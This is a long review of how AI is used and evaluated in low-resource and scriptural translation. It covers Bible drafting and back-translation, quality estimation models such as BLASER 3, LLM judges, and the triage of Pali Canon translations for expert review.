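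BT Servant, from unfoldingWord, answers translators' questions on WhatsApp. Mission Network News' *BT Servant expedites Bible translation work* (2026) reports that the tool draws on a "tightly controlled library" rather than resources from all over the world. This should reduce the risk of unsuitable sources, but its answers can still misrepresent a good one. Wycliffe Associates' *Artificial Intelligence* summarises an experiment in which a model retrieved passages from multilingual biblical texts before answering. Retrieval improved the answers, but the researchers considered the method useful only where perfect accuracy was not required.

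### What faster drafting does to the queue

By Funnell's round figures, a consultant checks 100 verses a day for 100 days a year, or 10,000 verses a year. That is just enough to keep up with ten teams that each finish 1,000 verses a year, the pace of an eight-year New Testament. If AI drafts let those teams finish 50% more, the consultant's backlog would grow by 5,000 verses a year.

| | Verses arriving each year | Verses checked each year | Verses waiting after four years |
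|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting by hand | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Teams 50% faster | 15,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Teams 50% faster, consultant 20% faster | 15,000 | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Teams 50% faster, consultant 20% slower | 15,000 | 8,000 | 28,000 |

In the second row, the consultant is two years behind after four years. The third row assumes that AQuA improves overall efficiency by 20%, the top of one consultant's 10–20% estimate, and the queue still grows. The last row assumes that AI drafts contain subtler errors, which take longer to find. If AI improves the drafts, as Duncan's field study suggests it can, checking may get faster instead.

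A 50% increase is probably too high an estimate for many teams, because the first draft is only part of their work. If drafting takes a third of a team's time and AI halves that time, the team saves a sixth of its time and finishes 20% more verses a year. A consultant who worked 20% faster could keep up.

When drafts pile up, agencies can train more consultants, check several languages together or check less. ETEN's *Greek Room*, a review for funders of translation tools, describes the software as a way to reduce the need for consultant-level checking "in all instances". That makes sense for spelling, but no published figures show what share of errors of meaning the tools catch. United Bible Societies warned in 2023 that pressure to work "faster, cheaper and better" threatened quality most of all. Jones (2025), who works for the translation agency Seed Company, argues that the main obstacle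 to faster, faithful translation is new translators' lack of training in critical thinking. If Jones is right, AI will make the number of drafts grow faster than the number of people who can judge them.

### When the model already knows the verse

Scripture Forge can also produce back-translations. A team that has back-translated Matthew, Mark and Luke can train a model on those books and use it to back-translate John. SIL says the results need editing but are usually much better than the drafts into the local language. These back-translations could save a consultant with no back-translator available weeks of waiting.

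A large language model used for back-translation may repeat a familiar Bible verse instead of translating what the draft says. To avoid this problem with people, unfoldingWord looks for back-translators who do not know the Bible well, but a large language model has probably been trained on many English versions. Suppose a draft of Matthew 6:25 loses its "not" and tells people to worry about their lives. A model that recognises the verse may still write "do not worry about your life", and the consultant will see nothing wrong. The risk is probably greatest in languages the model has little training data for, because it has to guess more. A model trained only on the team's own books could make a similar mistake, since Matthew, Mark and Luke tell many of the same stories in similar words. Translators already have general-purpose models for related work. ETEN's *OBT Helper* describes a set of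 ChatGPT assistants that analyse back-translations, among other tasks.

No published study appears to have tested the problem on scripture. The closest evidence comes from *When Flores Bloomz Wrong* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which studied Bloomz, a model whose training data included a well-known set of test sentences. The researchers changed the wording of the source sentences and asked for translations into Tamil. In one test, they replaced the original Vietnamese sentences with machine translations from Portuguese. The model's Tamil still scored 79 out of 100 for word overlap with the reference translation. On English-to-Tamil sentences from other collections, it scored close to zero, so it was recalling the Tamil rather than translating. Some altered sources that shared almost no wording with the originals still produced scores of 20 to 60.

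Replacing every name in a sentence lowered the overlap by 10 to 20 points. Tan and colleagues suggest using this drop to detect memorisation, but a comparison model that had not trained on the sentences also lost about 10 points, presumably in part because the new names could not match the old reference. The experiment shows that a changed source can still trigger memorised text. But the researchers did not introduce errors such as a missing "not", and Bloomz is a fairly small model that had trained directly on the test sentences.

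Research on ancient texts also supports this. *Data Contamination in Neural Hieroglyphic Translation* (2026) found that five models scored 29 to 47 points higher on word overlap when test material had leaked into their training data. Scores on COMET, the neural measure, also rose, from 0.62–0.68 to 0.87–0.92. High scores could therefore hide the problem. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026), a study of the Greek physician Galen, provides weaker evidence. The models did better on a text with two published English translations, but their wording differed substantially from both, and memorisation could explain only part of the gap.

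As a simple test, researchers could take approved verses, remove a negation or swap two names, and have a model back-translate them alongside non-biblical sentences with the same errors. If the errors disappeared more often from the verses, the model would be filling in the familiar text. Until someone runs this test, a clean AI back-translation of a famous verse is weak evidence that the draft is right. A word-by-word gloss is probably safer, because the model has less chance to complete the sentence from memory.

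### Who should write the first draft

SIL and its partners present AI drafts as raw material for human translators. SIL's readiness criteria include trained translators, preferably ones who have translated at least one book by hand, and churches, consultants and funders who understand what the technology can and cannot do. Jang would let AI make routine drafting decisions but wants people to keep final authority over exegesis and theology. He also wants translators to gain experience translating by hand first, so that they can recognise subtle errors. Wycliffe Associates, which favours church-owned AI, holds that AI should never replace human decision-making.

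United Bible Societies sets a stricter rule in its 2023 position paper, which requires "local human engagement" with the source text from the start and rules out translating from other modern translations. SIL's standard example, in which a model drafts Genesis from the NIV, would break that rule even if a translator later compared every verse with the Hebrew.

Heath goes further and argues, on ethical and theological grounds, that native speakers who belong to the culture should continue to write the first drafts, though AI could still help with research and quality control. Dekker asks whether machine drafting would weaken the effect of scripture on the people who translate it. SIL's developers make a social argument for machine drafting. They say that in some cultures it is awkward to criticise a colleague's draft, but nobody minds criticising a computer's. The most relevant evidence is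 Duncan's field study. According to Bryson, it supports giving translators an AI draft as a reference over giving them none, but does not settle whether they should edit that draft directly.

*Theological Bias in AI-Generated and AI-Checked Translations* (Lindsley, 2025) examines how biases in training data affect both drafting and checking. If the drafting and checking models have learned the same interpretation of a disputed verse, the checking model is unlikely to flag it.

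The Buddhist translation project 84000 sets limits on AI similar to Heath's. It is translating the Tibetan canon into English, and has yet to publish about 30% of the Kangyur, the collection of the Buddha's words, and nearly all of the larger Tengyur. Its policy still forbids AI first drafts of canonical texts intended for publication. Staff may use AI to compare source editions, align Tibetan with English, and look for errors or omissions in human translations, but not as the main authority for choosing between interpretations. Qualified scholars must review all the output, and staff must record the prompts and the model they used.

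The 84000 project argues that a trustworthy translation needs someone who can justify it and take responsibility for it, and that an AI system can do neither. Most Bible projects lack outsiders who know the target language, whereas 84000's readers know English but usually cannot read the Tibetan source. They depend on the project's translators to catch fluent mistranslations, and 84000 fears that translators who leave the drafting to AI will gradually lose the ability to catch these errors.

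## Automatic scoring for languages with few evaluators

Meta's Omnilingual MT translates from about 1,600 languages, far more than any team could find raters for. Alastruey and colleagues collected human ratings for 161 translation directions involving 119 language varieties. (English to Swahili and Swahili to English count as two directions.) They had to rely on automatic scores for the other languages.

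The raters used a five-point scale for meaning that also takes account of formality and the surrounding paragraph. In a comparison across 14 translation directions, they agreed with each other much better on this scale than on an older one. Agreement was 0.80 compared with 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. But the ratings leave out some of the system's worst languages, because the team cancelled the rest of the work in several directions after more than 80% of the first batch received the lowest score.

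To estimate quality in languages without raters, the researchers used human translations of the Bible in 1,560 languages. They translated verses from each language into English and scored the results with MetricX, a neural metric from Google that can use both the source and a reference translation. They then used the translation directions that had human ratings to fit a curve that converts a MetricX score into the rating a person would probably give. By this estimate, the system translates about 440 languages passably into English, meaning that their predicted average rating is above 2.5 out of 5.

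The method assumes that a MetricX score means the same thing whether or not the source language has raters. This is fairly plausible because the scored text is always English. The use of the Bible is a bigger weakness, because the model may have memorized some verses, so the estimate may be too high for a new medical leaflet.

### How a quality estimation model learns to score

Alastruey and colleagues also built BLASER 3, a QE model for texts without a reference translation. An embedding network, the encoder, turns the source and the translation into vectors of 1,024 numbers each. The program then calculates the difference and the product of each pair of corresponding numbers, which gives another 2,048 numbers. A small network turns all 4,096 numbers into one score between 0 and 1.

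The encoder stays fixed during training. Only the small network changes, to bring its scores closer to human ratings by minimising the average squared error:

L = (1/N) Σ (sᵢ − ŝᵢ)²

N is the number of rated translations, sᵢ is the human rating of translation i on a scale from 0 to 1, and ŝᵢ is the model's score. If people rated a translation 0.40 and the model scores it 0.83, the squared error is about 0.185. A score of 0.45 would reduce it to 0.0025.

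The team had 1.6 million rated translations in 204 translation directions, from projects that used six rating methods. To broaden this data, they had five systems translate 2 million sentences and used MetricX to score the results against reference translations. They then trained BLASER 3 to predict those scores without the references.

A language without ratings contributes nothing to the formula, so training never corrects the model for giving its bad translations high scores. The model has to rely on the encoder and on what it learned from other languages. If the encoder has learned little of the language, a correct translation and a faulty one may get almost the same vector, and the small network cannot separate them. When the vectors carry little information, minimising squared error also pushes scores close to the average rating. A middling score may therefore mean that the translation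 is mediocre, or that its vector carries too little information to score it reliably.

Alastruey and colleagues tested BLASER 3 by rank correlation, which measures how closely two rankings of the same translations agree. A value of 1 means identical order and 0 means no relationship. The table gives the average correlation with human ratings across 77 translation directions for BLASER 3 and two established QE models.

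| | Into English | Out of English | English on neither side | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLASER 3 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| MetricX (without a reference) | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| xCOMET | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.43 |

BLASER 3 is clearly better at scoring translations into English, but has no advantage for translations out of English. The researchers suspect this is because the encoder processes well-formed source sentences better than translations full of errors. As a rough guide, if scores and ratings both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.46 means that the model puts about two in three pairs of translations in the right order, compared with one in two by guessing.

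BLASER 3's training data included human ratings for all 77 test directions. The test therefore measures how well the model scores new sentences in those languages, but not how well it scores sentences in the hundreds of languages without ratings. A better test would leave every rating for one language out of the training data, then use those ratings to check the model's scores for that language.

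Automatic scores often fail to reflect that a translation is in the wrong language, so the team multiplied each score by a language-identification program's confidence that the language was right. This raised BLASER 3's average correlation from 0.47 to 0.52 in a slightly different comparison. This adjustment may not help with closely related varieties. When systems translated English into Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, raters marked the translations down, but the automatic scores did not reflect the error.

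### Asking a language model to judge

An LLM can judge translations without being trained on ratings. Its prompt asks for a score and often a list of errors. GEMBA is a well-known prompt of this kind, and researchers have tried it on Pali scripture. An LLM judge can explain that a translation omits a phrase, whereas many QE models give only a score, including the COMET-QE model that other researchers showed to physicians.

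An LLM judge has to know the language it is scoring. Marivate warns that these models have the same imbalance in their training data as the systems they evaluate, and often miss local cultural nuances. A judge's explanation of an error could be fluent but wrong, and someone who cannot read the language could not tell.

Studies disagree on how LLM judges compare with QE models. *Beyond Scalar Scores* (Sindhujan, Koushik and colleagues, 2026) concludes from earlier work that LLM judges agree less with human raters in low-resource languages and often do worse than the QE model COMETKiwi. Malayalam has tens of millions of speakers, but the paper's human ratings are the first for training QE models on English-to-Malayalam translation. Three people rated each of 5,000 translations and added short remarks, such as "Missed some parts".

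Small language models trained on these scores and remarks outperformed larger LLMs and leading QE models on the same language pair. This is promising because collecting 4,000 training examples is manageable for many languages. However, the prompt in these experiments includes the raters' remarks. If the model also receives them during testing, the result would not apply to a translation that nobody has read.

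*Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization* (Kulkarni, Yari and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite ranking. It compared 29 automatic measures with native speakers' ratings in Hindi, Bengali, Marathi, Gujarati, Tamil and Telugu, and LLM judges agreed best with the speakers. The two results may be compatible, because the neural metrics in this comparison included COMET and xCOMET but not COMETKiwi, and all six languages have far more digital text than most of the 1,600. The researchers also removed translations on which the raters disagreed strongly, which probably made the test easier.

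Their other main finding is less reassuring for anyone checking a medical text: the translation measures tracked fluency better than accuracy.

The language of the instructions can affect how well a model judges. Kulkarni and colleagues got better results on translation when they wrote the prompt in the language under test. *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri, 2026) found that English instructions worked better for judging Spanish and Basque, but the models were scoring answers to general questions, not translations. Training small judge models on similar examples in three languages raised their average correlation with the correct scores in Basque from 0.57 to 0.77. However, GPT-4o had written the answers to fit those scores, so the gain doesn't show that the models agree more closely with Basque speakers.

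### Nine evaluators in 41,412 directions

*Model-Based Quality Assessment for Massively Multilingual Parallel Data* (Ibrahim, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine evaluators that work without a reference translation, including quality estimation (QE) models and LLM judges. Most language pairs have no human ratings, so the researchers used FLORES-200, a test set in which professionals translated the same sentences into more than 200 language varieties. Pairing 204 of these varieties gives 41,412 translation directions. The researchers reasoned that a reliable evaluator should score these professional translations close to 1.

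No automatic evaluator gave professional translations high scores in every translation direction. MetricX had the highest overall average, at 0.62. ReMedy, a model trained on human preferences between translations, gave the highest average score in 39.5% of directions but ranked fourth overall. In 18.3% of directions, even the highest-scoring evaluator gave the professional translations less than 0.5 on average. A developer who used 0.5 as the pass mark in those directions could reject many good translations.

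Scores were higher when an evaluator's documentation listed both languages as supported. When it listed only one, support for the target language mattered more. Qwen3-4B, a small LLM, averaged 0.65 when only the target language was supported and 0.41 when only the source was. The second case resembles that of a doctor translating English instructions into a small language, where the evaluator is weaker in the target language.

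Combining the evaluators worked less well than using MetricX alone. The plain average of all nine scored 0.46, and giving the better evaluators more weight raised this only to 0.50, compared with 0.62 for MetricX. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that weak evaluators dilute the signal from strong ones, and they recommend choosing an evaluator for each translation direction.

Part of that result is arithmetic, since an average can never exceed the highest score in it. The test also treats every high score as correct, because it contains no deliberately bad translations. A program that gave every sentence a 1 would win in all 41,412 directions. Qwen3-4B scored higher than two larger models from the same family, but it may judge better or just score more leniently.

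Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that their test can show that an evaluator fails good translations, but not that it passes bad ones. The test gives a good reason not to use one evaluator and one pass mark for every language. It is still unknown whether averaging also makes bad translations harder to detect.

The researchers also tested whether four embedding models could find the correct translation of a sentence among all the others in the test set. The best model usually ranked it first or close to first, but which model was best often depended on the translation direction. Picking the correct translation from unrelated sentences is much easier than detecting that a translation has omitted the word "not".

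### How closely scores agree with native speakers

Automatic measures look less reliable when compared directly with native speakers' ratings. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) had one native speaker each of Bengali, Thai and Chinese rate translations of the same 315 English prompts from MultiJail, a test of whether AI models refuse harmful requests. The researchers then compared the ratings with four automatic measures: LaBSE, COMET, COMETKiwi and xCOMET.

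The average rank correlation within each language was 0.29 for Bengali, 0.24 for Thai and 0.09 for Chinese. Under the same bell-curve assumption, the measures would order about 60% of pairs correctly in Bengali, 58% in Thai and 53% in Chinese. For Chinese, the LaBSE score was essentially unrelated to the native speaker's ratings.

Chinese has more digital text than almost any other language, so a shortage of text cannot explain the low figure. The type of text may be part of the reason. One prompt asked how to "roofie" someone's drink, meaning to drug it, and the Chinese version asked how to drink it secretly. The ratings may also have been too similar to rank well, since the native speakers found notable problems in only about 11% of the translations across the three languages. Each language had only one rater, whose inconsistencies also lower the correlation.

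Zhang and colleagues suggest that automatic measures may be more reliable for low-resource languages than people expect. Their evidence is weak because it covers only three languages with one rater each, and one of the three, Bengali, has much more text than most languages in Meta's system. In the larger dataset from Alastruey and colleagues, the best correlation with human ratings was 0.62 between high-resource languages and 0.49 when neither language was high-resource. Agreement tends to be lower for small languages, but it is not always high for large ones.

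### When a lion becomes an alligator

A useful score has to catch errors that leave a sentence fluent and on topic. One such error is confusing words of the same kind, such as translating "lion" as "alligator" or "orange" as "purple". Nielsen, Caswell and colleagues (2025) studied this error in 122 low-resource languages in *Alligators All Around*. In an earlier example from Twi, a language of Ghana, the translation changed a person's wish to be a dog for a day into a wish to be a crocodile.

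The systems in the study had learned mostly from text in single languages rather than from paired translations. They could learn which words appear in similar sentences, but had less evidence about which animal each word named. Numbers, months and days of the week are confused in the same way. In one sentence from Udmurt, a language of Russia, a timetable that ran from Monday to Saturday was translated as running from Monday to Friday. A similar error on a prescription could make a patient miss a day's medicine.

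To measure the problem, the researchers listed words for animals, colours, numbers, weekdays and months, then found every reference translation that contained one. The confusion rate is the share of these words in the references that the system replaced with a different word from the same group. It averaged 3.8% across all 122 languages and 8.3% in the worst fifth.

Gemini 1.5 Pro was then asked to correct the translations using a 4,000-entry dictionary for each language. In the worst fifth of languages, the confusion rate fell by more than 40%, from 8.3% to 4.8%. The letter-overlap score ChrF rose only from 45.3 to 46.3, so a developer who watched only ChrF would hardly have noticed the original errors or the improvement.

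QE models may also struggle with these errors, since words that appear in similar sentences tend to have similar vectors. Meta's tests showed problems even with Swedish, a well-resourced language. One system changed cucumbers to tomatoes when translating "One of the cucumbers grew bigger". Under the rating guidelines this deserved a 2 out of 5, but the automatic scores penalised it less. Alastruey and colleagues found the same leniency more generally when a system got one key word wrong and almost everything else right.

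A program could look for such errors by checking words against a dictionary, but word endings make this difficult. The Udmurt word for April changes its ending in the phrase "in April 2020", so a search for the dictionary form finds nothing. Among the words that Gemini corrected, the dictionary form appeared in the source only 56% of the time. For the same reason, Nielsen and colleagues measured confusion only in translations into English. They could not reliably count it in translations into the 122 languages, which are the translations a local patient would have to read.

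### How reliable the human standard is

All these tests depend on human translations or human ratings, and in a small language both may come from a few people. *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025) covers Kanuri, which has about 9.7 million speakers in and around Nigeria. Three native speakers translated the test sentences, back-translated the machine output and judged its fluency.

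As a precaution, nobody back-translated a sentence they had already translated, and an English speaker from outside the project judged accuracy by comparing the back-translations with the original. Even so, if all three Kanuri speakers misunderstood the same medical term, the mistake could appear in both the reference and the back-translation. The researchers also expected ChrF to give lower scores to acceptable Kanuri that differed from the reference.

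FLORES, the basis of the test by Ibrahim and colleagues, has raised similar concerns. *Languages Still Left Behind* (2025) describes an audit of its successor, FLORES+, in Asante Twi, Japanese, South Azerbaijani and Jinghpaw, a language spoken mainly in Myanmar. For each language, a native speaker fluent in English reread the translations and graded any errors as minor, major or critical. The original FLORES paper reported a quality score without explaining in detail how to calculate it, so the auditors had to write their own formula. Marivate also points to a 2024 project by Abdulmumin and colleagues that corrected FLORES translations in four African languages.

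Some of the low scores that Ibrahim and colleagues treat as failures could be correct, because some FLORES translations may be wrong. MultiJail's translations were supposed to be done by native speakers too, yet Zhang and colleagues' raters judged 40 of 945 poor or unintelligible and found notable problems in another 66.

Errors in the reference can also distort metrics that use the source. Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026), in *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, took good translations and replaced either the source or the reference with an unrelated sentence. For German to English, COMET's average score was 0.89 with the correct texts, 0.85 with the wrong source and 0.43 with the wrong reference. Across all the language pairs, the wrong reference lowered the score more than ten times as much as the wrong source. An unrelated sentence is a more extreme fault than a mistranslated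 word, but the experiment suggests that a faulty reference would mostly determine COMET's score even when the source contradicts it.

More ratings would help, and Marivate describes ways to get more information from a small number of them. Developers can ask people to rate the sentences that best distinguish between systems, or those for which a model's predictions are least certain. Finding those sentences requires some initial ratings, which the smallest languages do not have.

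### Tuning a system on its own grade

Developers use automatic scores to measure finished systems, but they can also use them to filter training data, choose the best of several translations or reward a model during training. If they then grade the system with the same metric, the score will probably overstate the quality of its translations.

Suppose a metric's score is q + e, where q is the quality a qualified checker would find and e is the metric's error. Choosing translations with high scores favours both good translations and ones the metric overrates. For example, a system might produce two versions of a sentence about a lion. The first is correct but slightly awkward, with a q of 0.80 and a score of 0.78. The second is fluent but replaces the lion with an alligator, and it has a q of 0.50 and a score of 0.82. A developer who keeps the second version raises the reported score by 0.04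 but lowers the real quality by 0.30.

When developers use a metric's scores to train a translation model on millions of sentences, the model can learn to produce whatever the metric overrates. Native speakers could notice the problem in Spanish, but in a language without raters, the rising score may be the only evidence of translation quality.

Grading with a different metric helps if the two make different errors. Alastruey and colleagues used MetricX instead of BLASER 3 to estimate how many languages their system handles well. MetricX has a different encoder, whereas one version of the system shares its encoder with BLASER 3. If that shared encoder misrepresents a sentence, both the translation and its BLASER 3 score could be wrong.

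But the two metrics are not fully independent, because BLASER 3 was trained partly on MetricX scores. If MetricX tends to miss errors where a translation names the wrong animal, BLASER 3 may have learned to miss them too, and agreement between the two would be weak evidence that a translation is right.

The researchers used both metrics, along with ChrF where references existed, to choose which systems people would rate in the second round. A system that the metrics scored too low could have dropped out before anyone read its translations. However, people rated mostly different sentences from the ones used to choose the systems, so the final grade did not depend on the metrics. Developers with a much smaller budget could do the same by keeping a few hundred human-rated sentences in each language out of tuning.

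## Choosing which translations of ancient texts an expert should read

Bible translators and doctors mostly translate into a language few people can check, but with ancient scripture, the original is usually in the language few people know. When a model translates Pali into English, any English reader can judge whether the result is fluent, but only someone who knows Pali can tell whether it is faithful. In one Pali verse, the daughters of Māra, the tempter of Buddhist legend, ask their father which man has upset him and promise to tie that man up and bring him back. In an AI translation, they tell their father "we will bind you with the snare of lust", which reads smoothly but wrongly makes him the person they plan to bind. Metzger, Phophichit and Dhammahaso (2026) discuss the error in *From Outliers to Errors*, an audit of Pali translations by four leading models.

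Checkers can compare an AI translation with a published one only if one exists, and even then a difference may not be an error, since translations can differ and still be faithful. Metzger and Phophichit (2026) explain in *PaliBench*, a collection of test passages with three human translations each, that one translator may use a Latinate philosophical word for a doctrinal term, another may use everyday English, and a third may keep the Pali.

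In *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, Máté Metzger studied how to use an expert's limited time. Three models (DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.6 Plus and Grok 4.3) each translated 15,493 passages of the Pali Canon, the scripture of Theravada Buddhism, for a total of 46,479 translations. Metzger avoided the strongest models, partly because of their cost and partly because the study needed enough errors. He then used five signals to rank the translations from riskiest to safest. None of the signals uses an existing English translation, so they would also work on a text that nobody has translated.

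### The five signals

Source novelty measures how unusual the Pali passage is, so a project can calculate it before translating anything. It combines four measurements: how many rare words the passage has for its length, how many rare five-letter sequences, how many stock phrases it shares with the rest of the canon, and how closely it resembles its five nearest neighbours. Metzger converts each measurement to a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the average:

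novelty = (z(rare words) + z(rare letter sequences) − z(stock phrases) − z(resemblance)) / 4

A passage with z-scores of 1.5 for rare words, 1.1 for rare letter sequences, −0.8 for stock phrases and −0.6 for resemblance has a novelty of 1.0. The Tibetan translation project 84000 says a language model is less likely to translate an unusual word or passage well, because the quality of its translation depends on how closely the text resembles its training material. This is a reason to expect more errors in passages like this one.

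The distance between source and translation is how far apart an embedding model places the Pali and the English. A large distance may mean the translation changed the meaning, if the model represents Pali well enough.

To measure disagreement among models, Metzger calculates how far each model's translation vector is from the average of the other two. If the daughters capture the Buddha in DeepSeek's and Qwen's translations but capture Māra in Grok's, Grok's should be the furthest from the others. But if two models make the same mistake, the correct translation becomes the outlier and looks the riskiest.

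GPT-5.5 back-translated each English version into Pali, and a program compared the letters with the original. Metzger told the model not to reconstruct the source text from memory, but did not test whether it followed this instruction. The Pali Canon is public and full of repeated formulas, so a model could restore a phrase that the English had lost, as it might with a famous Bible verse.

GEMBA, the most expensive signal, is a score from an LLM judge. Kocmi and Federmann (2023) introduced it in *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality*. In the version without a reference, which *When LLMs Struggle* (2025) reprints in full, the judge sees only the source and the translation and gives a score from 0 ("no meaning preserved") to 100 ("perfect meaning and grammar"). Metzger subtracts each score from 100 to get a risk, then averages the risks from three judges.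 Averaging helps because a single judge often gives different translations the same score. In the 2023 experiments, GPT-4 gave about 60% of translations exactly 95 when it had no reference.

Metzger tried two panels of judges. The stronger panel was GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The other used models of the same class as the translators: DeepSeek, Qwen and Grok, with Kimi K2.6 added so that no model had to score its own work.

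### Labelling 3,000 translations

To test the signals, Metzger needed to know which translations were wrong, but labelling all 46,479 would have cost too much. Metzger therefore made a preliminary ranking of the translations by risk, giving equal weight to novelty, disagreement and the distance between source and translation. Metzger took the 500 riskiest, then drew 500 at random from the rest of the top fifth and 500 from each of the four lower fifths.

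Three LLMs labelled each of these 3,000 translations as valid or as having a minor or major error, and the majority label was final. They could consult a published English translation by the monk Bhikkhu Sujato. Their definition of a major error was slightly wider than the earlier one because it also covered unsupported additions and confusion over who does what. The panel found 207 major errors, 140 of them among the 500 riskiest translations.

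Risky translations make up a much larger share of the sample than of the full collection, so Metzger weighted the results. Each of the 500 riskiest translations counts once, and each one sampled from the bottom fifth counts as about 19. The estimated rate of major errors across the collection is 2.9%, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.3% to 3.5%. Part of this estimate depends on only nine major errors that the panel found in the sample from the bottom fifth, which represent about 167 in the full collection.

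Metzger, who has formal training in Pali, also labelled 500 of the 3,000 translations, choosing many because the automatic checks disagreed. Of the 91 that Metzger considered major errors, the panel had labelled 85 as major. It had also given that label to 26 that Metzger considered minor errors and six that Metzger considered valid. The panel therefore overcounted major errors in this sample, so the 2.9% may be slightly too high.

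One person's labels are a weak standard, but finding more people is hard. Metzger and colleagues could not assemble a panel for their audit of people who knew Pali well and were fluent enough to judge the English. Specialists also don't always agree. In *MITRA-zh-eval*, Nehrdich, Chen and colleagues (2025) had five specialists in Buddhist Chinese rate 182 machine translations from 1 to 5. The average rank correlation between two specialists was only 0.4, though they had received no joint training.

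### Ranking without a judge

The table shows what an expert would find by reading the riskiest fifth of the 46,479 translations. The first row shows what the expert would find by choosing translations at random instead.

| Ranking | Major errors caught | Share of translations read that contain a major error |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 20% | 2.9% |
| Distance between source and translation | 36.5% | 5.4% |
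| Disagreement among models | 40.9% | 6.0% |
| Source novelty | 48.7% | 7.1% |
| Novelty plus disagreement | 60.6% | 8.9% |

The combined score in the last row gives novelty a weight of 0.7 and disagreement a weight of 0.3. Metzger chose the weights using the same 3,000 labels, which makes the result look somewhat better than it would on new text. When Metzger chose weights on some passages and tested them on others, recall averaged 54.9%.

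Novelty is surprisingly the best signal when used alone, even though it is the same for all three versions of a passage and so cannot distinguish a good translation from a bad one. Disagreement can distinguish them, and there is some evidence that models tend to fail on different passages. In the audit by Metzger and colleagues, the judges found major errors in 150 passages, and in 132 of these only one model's version had a major error. The judges did not examine versions that stayed close to the published translations, so the true overlap may be larger.

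Back-translation added little to novelty and disagreement. On the 3,000 labelled items, back-translation alone had an AUC of 0.824, compared with 0.820 for the other two combined. Using all three raised the AUC only to 0.832, because back-translation mostly caught the same errors.

In a small trial, a reduced version of the quality estimation model COMETKiwi ranked the Pali translations hardly better than chance. The full model did well on the Greek sentence pairs described earlier, but quality estimation models learn from human ratings, mostly for modern languages. A project that adopted COMETKiwi for Pali because of its Greek results would get scores that looked normal but were almost useless for judging the translations.

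### Stronger judges

GEMBA was by far the best signal, especially with the stronger judges. The stronger judges gave an average score of 95.2 to translations the labelling panel considered valid, 87.0 to those with minor errors and 69.3 to those with major ones. The riskiest tenth of the 3,000 items by these scores contained 81.6% of the major errors, compared with 61.4% when the judges were of the same class as the translators.

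| AUC for major errors | Labels from the LLM panel (3,000 items) | Metzger's labels (500 items) |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger judges | 0.970 | 0.924 |
| Judges of the translators' own class | 0.885 | 0.789 |

The 0.970 probably overstates how well the stronger judges perform, because the same three models also produced the labels. If all three misunderstood a doctrinal term, they could label a faulty translation as valid and then give it a high score as GEMBA judges, which the test would count as correct. Sujato's translation, which the models had only when labelling, would have corrected some of these misunderstandings, but probably not all.

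Metzger's labels do not have this problem, and with them the stronger judges' AUC falls to 0.924. If the shared models explained these judges' whole advantage, the gap between the two panels should shrink with Metzger's labels, but it grows from 0.085 to 0.135. The advantage therefore looks real, though the size of the gap is uncertain because Metzger chose many of the 500 items by the stronger panel's scores, including both easy and difficult cases for that panel.

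Another comparison exaggerates the drop. Against Metzger's labels, the riskiest tenth by the stronger judges' scores contained only 47.3% of the major errors, down from 81.6%. Most of this difference is arithmetic, though Metzger presents it as the effect of using human labels. A tenth of 500 is 50 translations, and there were 91 major errors, so even a perfect ranking could have caught only 55%. Of the 50 translations the judges ranked riskiest, 43 contained a major error.

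The audit by Metzger and colleagues roughly reversed the roles. Grok and the three models from Metzger's stronger panel translated, while DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen judged. One of the researchers also labelled 300 of the translations and found 15 major errors. The judges labelled 10 of the 15 as major and the other five as minor, even though they could see three published translations. With so few cases, this is weak support for the idea that judges do worse on translations by stronger models.

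A model also needs a minimum level of ability to judge translations. When Kocmi and Federmann tested nine GPT models on major modern languages, the smaller GPT-3 models' scores were close to random, and only GPT-3.5 and above could judge translations usefully.

GEMBA also worked for Buddhist Chinese. Nehrdich and colleagues found that GEMBA scores from Gemini 2.0 Flash tracked their five specialists' ratings better than BLEU, chrF or BLEURT did, and were about as useful for ranking without a reference translation as with one. They excluded Gemini's own translations from this comparison in case it favoured them.

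Metzger also tested the stronger judges on the most unusual Pali, where both translator and judge might struggle. They did almost as well on these passages (AUC 0.960) as on the most ordinary ones (0.978). Mixing novelty into their scores made the ranking worse because it moved good translations of difficult passages up the list. A simpler rule was to flag any translation that at least one of the three judges scored 60 or less. The panel had labelled 80% of the flagged translations as major errors, but the rule caught only about half of all major errors.

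A project that already translates with the strongest available model has no stronger model to judge the translations. This problem also matters for supervising AI more generally. Metzger's results suggest that judges of the same class as the translator would still be worth using, but would miss more errors than stronger judges would.

### The errors nobody reads

At a rate of 2.9%, the 46,479 translations contain about 1,363 major errors. An expert who follows the novelty-plus-disagreement ranking and reads the riskiest fifth reads 9,296 translations and finds 60.6% of the errors, or about 826. That leaves:

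1,363 − 826 = 537 major errors in 37,183 unread translations, or 1.4%

If the expert spends five minutes on each translation, the work takes about 775 hours, or 19 full-time weeks. About one in eleven of these translations contains a major error, and three in four contain no error. The unread translations then have about half the rate of major errors that the whole collection had, but about 1 in 70 still contains one. If recall is instead 54.9%, as measured on held-out data, about 615 major errors remain in the unread translations.

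This calculation assumes that the expert notices every major error in the translations they read. It also depends on the panel's estimate of the error rate. The number left unread ranges from about 420 to 640 over the confidence interval for that estimate.

Some errors occur in passages that look safe, which limits how much it helps to read more. With the weaker preliminary ranking, the expert could read four fifths of the collection and still miss 12% of the major errors.

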